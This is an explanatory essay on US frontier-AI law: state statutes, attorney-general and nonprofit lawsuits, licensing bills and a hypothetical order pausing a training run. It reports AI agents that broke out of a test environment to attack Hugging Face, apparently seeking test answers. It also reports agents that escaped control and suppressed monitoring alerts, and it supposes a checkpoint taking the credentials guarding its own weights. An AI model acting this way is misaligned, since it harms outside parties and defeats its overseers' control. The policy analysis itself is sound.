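California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. The laws require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not allow any official to block a model's release because it is unsafe. Anyone who wants a state to stop a developer has to persuade a judge. Several attorneys general and a group of nonprofits began trying to do so in the autumn of 2026.

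### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, roughly those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

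Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

Each developer writes its own framework and must follow it. A large developer that violates its framework is liable to a civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. If a company had promised to withhold models above a certain level of risk and then released one, the attorney general could sue, but would have fewer grounds to sue a company that had promised less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every half hour in the first half of 2026.

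New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers much the same companies as California's law. It gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois has passed a similar law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as a coherent regime with shared scope, definitions and core duties, plus a layer of audits. The audits seem to be Illinois's addition, since California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

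Lawmakers in two of these states tried to go further. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have prohibited the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act, but changes that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated removed it before the law took effect. More broadly, *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

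### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt (override) state laws but had not done so for frontier AI by June 2026. The House voted in 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, Donald Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's law stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress preempts it.

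The most serious proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says it would build on the framework emerging in the states, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center says it would preempt other state law. Developers would then follow one set of disclosure rules instead of three.

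A federal statute on frontier models might not end the lawsuits described below, because they rely on much older laws about business practices and public nuisances. The outcome would depend on whether Congress displaced only state AI laws or also stopped states from applying their general laws to AI developers.

### What a judge needs before stopping a company

The main statute in the California cases is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general can sue under it without showing that the state lost anything, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. Voters added that condition in 2004.

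A preliminary injunction lasts until the trial, and a permanent one follows a win at trial. Federal and Californian courts use slightly different tests.

| | Preliminary injunction | Permanent injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | The plaintiff will probably win and will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime; the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order | The plaintiff has won and faces harm that money can't repair; the balance of hardship favours an order, and it would not hurt the public interest |
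| California courts | The judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer before trial | The plaintiff has won, and the wrong is likely to continue or happen again |

California's attorney general has two advantages over a private plaintiff when seeking a preliminary injunction. If the state will probably win under a statute that provides for injunctions, such as the Unfair Competition Law, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave harm. The state also doesn't have to post a bond, which a private plaintiff must normally do to cover the company's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong.

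An injunction binds only the defendants and people acting with them, so it does not restrain a competitor that nobody has sued. It should restrict the company no more than is needed to remedy the wrong, and it must be clear enough for the company to know what would put it in contempt of court. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order to do something new but not an order to stop doing something. An order to install safeguards could therefore be suspended until the appeal is decided, while an order to stop testing until the safeguards were in place might take effect at once.

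Two federal cases involving OpenAI show how the size of a request affects whether a court grants it. In March 2025 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused Elon Musk's request to halt OpenAI's corporate conversion before trial. That November another judge in the same court issued a *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025) in favour of Cameo, which sells personal videos from celebrities, over OpenAI's use of the name "Cameo" for a feature of its video app. Cameo got the order within weeks of suing. A company can easily change a feature's name, and a judge can easily check that it has.

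### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet, and Hugging Face believes they were looking for answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face contacted it.

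California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had agreed a year earlier not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, sued the company and its foundation in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing while assuring the public that it strictly controlled the tests. He also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

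Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the community shares. He did not sue directly under SB 53, perhaps because that law is poorly suited to the attack. No one was hurt, so OpenAI probably had to report the incident under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

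He wants the court to order OpenAI to end the unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. He also wants restitution, the profits from the practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a separate violation.

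In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The comparison with other labs is a weak defence, since a company can't normally excuse a dangerous practice by showing that its competitors do the same. The new safeguards matter more, because a court will not issue an injunction over past conduct that is unlikely to recur. Bonta can answer that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

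The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioid painkillers in 2021, partly because the manufacturer did not control how people used its product after selling it. OpenAI would find it hard to use that argument because it was running the agents itself. The case is closer to a traditional nuisance, such as a factory leaking chemicals into a river. But OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company, in which the agents reached five customer datasets, did not interfere with a right of the general public.

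Bonta's case is stronger because he is not asking the court to end AI development. A judge could order OpenAI to test its models' hacking skills only on isolated computers, with live monitoring and outside inspectors to check whether it obeyed. Such an order would also apply to work inside the company before release, which Trump's voluntary review mostly does not cover. No court had ruled on the complaint by the end of November.

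### Florida and the eight states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over the safety of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in federal court, which Florida called "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT.

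Uthmeier's motion relies on the Hugging Face attack, similar incidents and OpenAI's own words. He argues that by asking the government "to tie them to the mast", the defendants have publicly endorsed such an order. But Altman could consistently want the government to slow down the whole industry and object to a Florida judge slowing down only OpenAI. The judge would also be deciding what the company may do in laboratories and data centres in other states, which OpenAI could argue goes well beyond protecting Floridians.

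The motion was still pending in mid-November. By then OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Florida's filing came before the pause but may not have caused it, since OpenAI was also under pressure over the incidents themselves. The pause helps OpenAI in court by making a temporary order look less urgent, but Florida can point out that the company could resume training whenever it decided its safeguards were good enough.

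On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI kept people talking to ChatGPT by making it too agreeable and having it simulate compassion. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about the chatbot's safety. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. OpenAI replied that it had already introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

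Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. This demand is hard to connect with the rest of the case. If a jury found that OpenAI had misled parents about a chatbot, a judge could order it to correct its advertising or change the chatbot, but would struggle to explain why the remedy should cover research on a different model. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also complain about hacking, and they would need to win on that point to have much hope of restricting development.

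### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which takes its name from the first plaintiff, they write that the defendants "must be stopped". According to Bot Mutiny, they call five practices unlawful:

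- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

According to Reuters, the nonprofits are asking the court to forbid the companies to develop ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar products any further. No defendant had responded in court by 13 November, and Meta declined to comment.

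To have standing, the nonprofits must show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering one of Aetna's policies. The nonprofits could point to staff time spent responding to AI incidents, although money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. The companies will probably reply that a group such as the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the plaintiffs, exists to warn people about AI and would have spent the money anyway. At least one of the four nonprofits can probably establish standing. This would have been harder in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation can't "spend its way into standing".

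**An unlawful or unfair practice.** No statute prohibits developing AGI. The nonprofits argue that it is a public nuisance, and they could also call it unfair, which would let a judge weigh its harm against its usefulness. The hacking claim is easier because breaking into computers is already illegal, but criminal hacking laws generally require intent, which the companies will deny.

The companies may also cite SB 53 in their defence, since it regulates frontier development without prohibiting it, and Californian courts won't treat a practice as unfair if lawmakers have clearly permitted it. But this defence could easily fail, because requiring safety reports from an industry doesn't necessarily mean approving everything it does.

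**Imminent harm.** The nonprofits have good evidence that agents hack computers, since the developers have admitted to several incidents. Their evidence of a catastrophe is largely warnings from the defendants' executives. Dario Amodei has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A judge can use a company's statements against it, but these don't establish when a disaster would happen or which model would cause it. Some are also old, such as Altman's remark in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".

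Courts have ruled before on requests to stop an activity that might cause a catastrophe. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected an attempt to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because the plaintiffs' fear that it would create a black hole was speculative. But in 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court closed a chemical waste site at Wilsonville before anyone had been hurt, after experts testified that the chemicals could leak or explode. One of the judges, Howard Ryan, added that a court should accept a lower probability of harm when the harm would be very severe.

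Ryan's principle is the best legal argument for the nonprofits. The AI case also looks more like Wilsonville than like the collider, because the people who run the industry share the plaintiffs' fears. But the experts at Wilsonville could describe how particular chemicals at the site would cause the damage. The nonprofits would need similar evidence about the models that these companies are training now.

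A total ban would also stop work on useful models and on safety, and it would not bind developers outside the case, including those in China. On the balance of harm, the companies will argue that the public would lose the benefits and keep most of the risk. This is a serious objection to a ban on all development, but a much weaker one to an order to stop AI agents from breaking into other people's computers.

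A ban before trial seems unobtainable because the four nonprofits would have to post a bond to cover the companies' losses. At Anthropic's spending rate in the first half of 2026, a month of research computing that it couldn't use for anything else would waste more than $700 million, and the bond would also have to cover four other companies. A judge has some discretion over the amount, but the nonprofits could hardly guarantee even a small part of it.

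**Supervision.** The nonprofits describe AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains. A developer can't know for certain at the start of a training run whether the finished model will fit that description, so it couldn't be sure whether it was obeying the order. A ban on self-improvement would raise a similar problem, because developers already use their models to write code and do research, and the judge would have to decide how much of this to allow.

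The judge could instead set a limit on computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, and appoint experts to monitor compliance. In 2002 a federal court approved a committee of technical experts to monitor Microsoft after its antitrust case. A limit on computing would be clearer, but the judge would be writing a general rule for five of the leading developers, which is normally a legislature's job. California appeals courts have said that judges may decline such cases when they are brought under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2007 one refused to enforce staffing levels across a chain of nursing homes, partly because a state agency was better placed to do it.

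Another difficulty is that the nonprofits sued Google LLC but not DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company whose researchers help build Gemini. A judge could order Google not to supply DeepMind with computing power, but would have less control over what the researchers in London did with computing power from another supplier.

Together, these problems make a general ban on frontier development very unlikely. The nonprofits are more likely to win an order that forbids the companies to run agents with hacking skills on internet-connected systems unless they meet specified safeguards. Such an order would be close to what Bonta wants from OpenAI but would apply to five companies.

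## What a licence for advanced models would require

Judges are reluctant to write general rules for AI developers, but Congress could do so by requiring developers to get a licence. Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must create a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process". A licensing law would have to specify who needs a licence, what an applicant must prove, who checks the proof and how long the check may take. It would also need rules for inspection, revocation and appeal.

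### Five proposals

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and forbid them to release an advanced system if they did not. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

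The most detailed text is U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Jay Obernolte introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Under the bill, companies would publish safety plans, private assessors would check the largest ones, and the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders. Companies would not need permission to release a model.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up those dangers. The government could then block or reverse a release. Anthropic (2026) published a longer framework alongside the essay, with several enforcement options.

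Dean Ball proposed an alternative later that month. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he wants the government to regulate companies instead of individual models. Private auditors would check each company against its own safety plan and examine how it controls the use of AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants.

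*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new federal agency with a range of remedies. Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security.

| | Who is covered | Who tests | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Fine developers who don't take part, but not refuse a release |
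| FRONTIER Act | Developers above the same threshold, with more duties for big spenders | Licensed private assessors | Suspend development, release or internal use in an emergency |
| Amodei | Models above a computing threshold | A government agency or authorised private bodies | Block or reverse a release |
| Ball | Companies, not models | Certified private auditors | Certify the auditors |
| Rasser | Frontier models that raise national security questions | A federal agency and accredited evaluators | Impose remedies from a patch to an emergency order |

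### The trigger

Both bills use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens, the fragments of words in the training data. The computer does about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only the active ones. For one trillion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, it gives:

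6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

This model would need a licence. With half as many active parameters and the same data, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ and the developer would not need one, although the smaller model might be nearly as capable. The rule is attractive because a developer can calculate this total before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the company's chips and electricity bills.

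The formula leaves out later training. If the developer of the smaller model used another 2 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards success, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act counts this later training, so it would cover the model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't specify whether later training counts, and a developer could argue that it doesn't.

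Computing at the time of use is harder to account for. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it produces. If a model with a trillion active parameters produced a billion tokens while working on one hard problem, it would use about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. This much computing can make a model far better at difficult tasks, but it would barely change the total. Distillation, which trains a model on text written by a stronger one, also gets around the threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion such tokens would need only 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

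Training methods also improve, so developers can reach the same capability with less computing each year. A threshold that was right in 2026 would let more dangerous models through over time unless somebody lowered it. Yet the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the energy secretary propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Anthropic suggests starting at 10²⁵ operations, a figure that also appears in the EU's AI Act, and reviewing the criteria every year.

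A capability trigger, such as the classified hacking threshold in Executive Order 14409, is closer to what the government is worried about. It would cover a small model that could hack into a bank and leave out a huge one that couldn't. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a developer couldn't use a capability trigger to find out whether it needs permission to start training. Testers may also miss an ability that users later discover. The best design probably combines computing and capability triggers. Developers would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, and would need a licence if the results showed that it crossed the capability threshold.

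*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead. The FRONTIER Act partly does this. Its strictest duties apply to a company that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A developer that had raised $20 billion but had no revenue would therefore escape assessment, however capable its model. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by covering companies with either high AI revenue or high spending.

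### The application and the standard

An application can be a short form or a full safety case. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would register each year, pay a fee and state who owned them. Officials couldn't reject a complete form, so registration would not be a licence in the ordinary sense. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand much more, including training data, code and model weights. Testers could learn more from the weights than from API access, but the government would then hold a second copy that spies could steal.

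The standard a model must meet is the most important part of a licence and the hardest to write. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not set one. Its programme would give the developer a report on the model's risks, but the developer could release the model even if the report was alarming. Under the bill, the department would recommend a permanent system, possibly with licences, within 360 days.

Assessors under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California's SB 53 does. Under this test, a company that expects its model to cure diseases could claim benefits large enough to justify almost any risk. Two honest assessors could also reach opposite answers, because neither the chance of a disaster nor the value of a future cure is known.

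Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if evaluators found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. The model's benefits would not offset that risk, but someone would still have to decide what counts as significant.

Ball's auditors would avoid the problem by checking whether a company had kept its own promises. Their work would be easier, but a company with a weak safety plan could pass.

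### How reactors and medicines get approved

The United States has long licensed products that can kill many people. In both nuclear power and medicine, the applicant bears the burden of proof.

| | Nuclear reactor | New medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| What the applicant must show | Reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect the public | That the drug is safe for its intended use, and substantial evidence that it works |
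| Time to decide | About four years for Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia | Usually 6 to 10 months for the final review, after years of trials |
| Check before the final decision | Inspectors check construction before the plant can load fuel | The company must notify the FDA before testing on people |

The owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012, but the first reactor did not enter commercial service until July 2023. In May 2025 Donald Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set an 18-month limit for deciding applications for new reactors. Amodei estimates that medicines typically take seven to eight years to get through the whole regulatory pipeline.

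Even an 18-month review would outlast several generations of AI models. More importantly, developers can't yet calculate how a model will behave, whereas an engineer can calculate what happens to a reactor if a pump fails. Developers also change models after release, while a drug stays the same molecule after approval. If they had to prove safety as strictly as a reactor's owner does, they might be unable to get a licence.

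The AI proposals mostly put the burden of proof on the government instead. In Rasser's scheme, no restriction could continue unless an independent body had validated the danger, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, so uncertainty would favour release. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is and whether officials could withdraw the model afterwards. They couldn't withdraw it if the developer had published the weights, so a licensing law could reasonably make the developer prove more before publishing weights than before offering API access.

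Drug regulation has a compromise that might suit AI. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug without approval. A law could similarly let developers start training a model or using it internally after giving notice, but require permission to release it.

### Missed deadlines

If a licensing authority misses its deadline, the law can treat the application as refused or approved. Automatic refusal lets an understaffed agency stop the industry without deciding anything, while automatic approval lets models through before such an agency has finished reviewing them. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal takes the second approach, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Government testers would have to evaluate each model but couldn't block it, and the developer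 could release it if they didn't finish in time.

American drug law once worked similarly. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a reviewer named Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept sending it back as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. An AI law with a 30-day limit should at least let testers stop the countdown when a developer hasn't given them what they need.

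### The testers

Government testers have no customers to please, but there are few of them. Rasser writes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that it would need $84 million a year to be properly equipped. That budget would pay for fewer than 30 testers if each cost as much as the average employee of OpenAI's British arm did in 2025. Rasser proposes special pay scales and staff on loan from the National Security Agency and national laboratories.

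Private assessors could pay higher salaries, but the FRONTIER Act would have developers hire their own. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this arrangement, and Anthropic concedes that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator. The FAA took a similar risk when it let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

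To keep assessors honest, the FRONTIER Act would have their reports go to the government and the developer at the same time. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the assessor only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. This protection might encourage good firms to enter the market, but it also gives assessors less reason to be careful.

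AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own money at stake when they assess the risk. That may work for moderate accidents, but an insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe whatever premium it charged has little reason to price that risk correctly.

Anthropic suggests that an agency rate evaluators and, in serious cases, assign the best ones at random. This seems better than letting developers choose. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a single government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of evaluators.

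### Conditions and inspection

A licence can allow some uses of a model and forbid others. Rasser describes four levels of response:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would patch the model and monitor it.
- For a model that gave moderate help to wrongdoers, the agency could narrow access and require more logging.
- For a highly dangerous ability behind safeguards that users can bypass, it could impose temporary restrictions until the developer fixed them.
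- For an acute threat to national security, it could issue an emergency order.

These levels would have given officials more choices in June 2026, but they might have placed the Fable 5 jailbreak on the last level, while Anthropic would have placed it on the first. For such disagreements, Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review in which testers would check the specific claim against their pre-release results. A temporary order could follow, with a full written decision due within 30 days.

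The law must also specify which changes need a new review. Reviewing every change would force a developer to wait for permission to install a better filter, but with no further reviews, it could get a licence for a model with safeguards and then remove them. The FRONTIER Act leaves officials to define a "substantial modification", which could include releasing the weights or adding a new feature.

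Inspection should start before release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models involved in that summer's cyberattacks were still in development or testing. A licence required only for release would have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use. Assessors would report on the largest developers at least every six months and could ask for unredacted records and access to staff. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

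### Revocation and appeal

The FRONTIER Act's closest equivalent to revoking a licence is an emergency order from the commerce secretary. The secretary could issue one after finding that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the model's development, internal use or release, or only certain users or functions. A temporary order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the secretary made a new finding. Orders would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

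A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing each day in the first half of 2026. Wilful violations could also carry up to ten years in prison, which would probably worry executives more than the fine.

The company could ask for a hearing within ten days of a temporary order. The secretary would have to rule within another 30 days, show the company the evidence and bear the burden of justifying the order. But the secretary would also choose the hearing officer, and no court could review a temporary order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Under this bill, the company would have received written reasons and perhaps a hearing in that time, but probably still no court review.

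The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should stop them from using export controls for this purpose. An official could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign intelligence service would get the model, one of the grounds in the June letter. A judge would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

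The bill would mostly override state laws on safety plans, audits and incident reports, but states could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers. California's nuisance case against OpenAI could therefore probably continue.

### Objections

Regulated companies often gain influence over their regulator, and the largest can most easily handle its paperwork. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicts that Amodei's plan will revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance.

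Anthropic would benefit from rules that kept competitors out, but this doesn't show that the rules are wrong. Rasser argues that the lack of a regulator had already led to capture in June, when Amazon's chief executive took a private report about Anthropic's model to senior officials. He proposes that Congress fund the agency directly, without industry fees, and require officials to wait before taking industry jobs.

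Scott Franklin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that imposing duties only on companies that spend heavily spares start-ups. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions protect them. A start-up's larger customers might still require it to meet the standards.

**Delay.** Ball warned in June that restricting models to a short list of approved companies would "break the AI industry within three to six months", according to SmarterX. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, so nobody knows whether he was right. Rasser thinks a 30-day review would add little time because developers already spend weeks testing their models, and that a known delay is less damaging than a sudden shutdown. His argument is convincing if the agency meets its deadlines. But a developer that expected to lead the market for only three months would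 still lose a third of that time if the review didn't overlap with its own tests.

Ball also argues that almost nobody setting AI policy in government has worked at a frontier developer. Certifying private auditors doesn't fully solve this, because the auditors would need the same scarce experts, and officials would still need to know enough to recognise a bad audit. Google's *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) would leave more of the work to the industry, proposing an industry-backed body, under federal oversight, to set standards and verify voluntary audits. Such a body might attract experts, but companies could decline to be audited.

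An official who can refuse licences can use that power to punish critics or help friends. The FRONTIER Act's protection against this is weak, because the commerce secretary would make the final decision and would only have to consult an under secretary whom the secretary had appointed. Anthropic suggests making the agency go to court for any remedy, letting it act only on specified violations, and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike. In an emergency the agency could act before going to court, but its order would expire if a court didn't uphold it.

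Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal, so a president might be able to remove them anyway. Anthropic's requirement to go to court looks more reliable, because a president can't dismiss a federal judge.

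## Ordering a company to stop developing a model

A licensing law that applied only to releases would let a company keep developing a model it could not release. No American statute clearly lets an official order a company to stop developing a model. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders against development, and members of Congress introduced two more bills on the subject between July and September 2026. One would let the government shut down a model that had escaped its developer's control. The other would halt work on all advanced models until a new federal department had written safety rules.

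### Why training is harder to stop than a release

Officials would find it harder to check that a company had stopped developing a model than that it had restricted the model's release. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, anyone else could confirm the limit by trying to use the model. Training takes place in data centres that also do other work, and outsiders may not know that it has begun. To check that it had stopped, officials would have to inspect those data centres or get records from a cloud provider.

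It is also unclear where development starts and ends. A developer runs many small experiments before a large training run. Afterwards, it improves the model through reinforcement learning, trains smaller models on the large model's answers and keeps adjusting the model after release. An order that forbade only the large run would let most of this work continue, while one that forbade all training would also block repairs, such as the new classifier that Anthropic trained to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak.

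A company that fully obeyed such an order would still keep the models it already had. Developers save copies of an unfinished model, called checkpoints, during training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as useful as the finished model. Staff could use it to write code and design experiments for its successor. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Banning only the model's release might even speed up this research for a while, because the company could use the chips it had set aside for customers.

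### A pause order for one training run

Suppose Congress has passed a law that lets the commerce secretary pause a model's development. A company in San Francisco is training a model on 100,000 chips that it rents in Texas. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the company gets through:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day

The planned run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 58 days. On day 30, after about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, an engineer gives the latest checkpoint an ordinary coding task. The model finds and uses the credentials that protect its own weights.

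The secretary must first make a written finding that explains what the model did, what harm could follow and why a milder measure, such as changing the credentials, would not be enough. The finding should concern this particular model, because a general statement that advanced AI is dangerous would apply equally to every competitor, and a judge would want to know why only one company had to stop.

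Most of the evidence for an order to stop development will come from the company. This gives companies a reason to test less or write less down, so the law would need to require testing during training and protect employees who report problems.

The order must then specify what the company may and may not do. It could draw the line like this:

| Activity | During the pause |
|---|---|
| Continuing the run, or starting it again under another name | Forbidden |
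| Reinforcement learning to make a checkpoint more capable | Forbidden |
| Training another model on a checkpoint's answers | Forbidden |
| Using a checkpoint for the company's own coding and research | Forbidden |
| Testing a checkpoint on isolated computers | Allowed |
| Retraining a copy to see whether a repair works | Allowed, up to a set amount of computing |
| Running and patching older models | Allowed |

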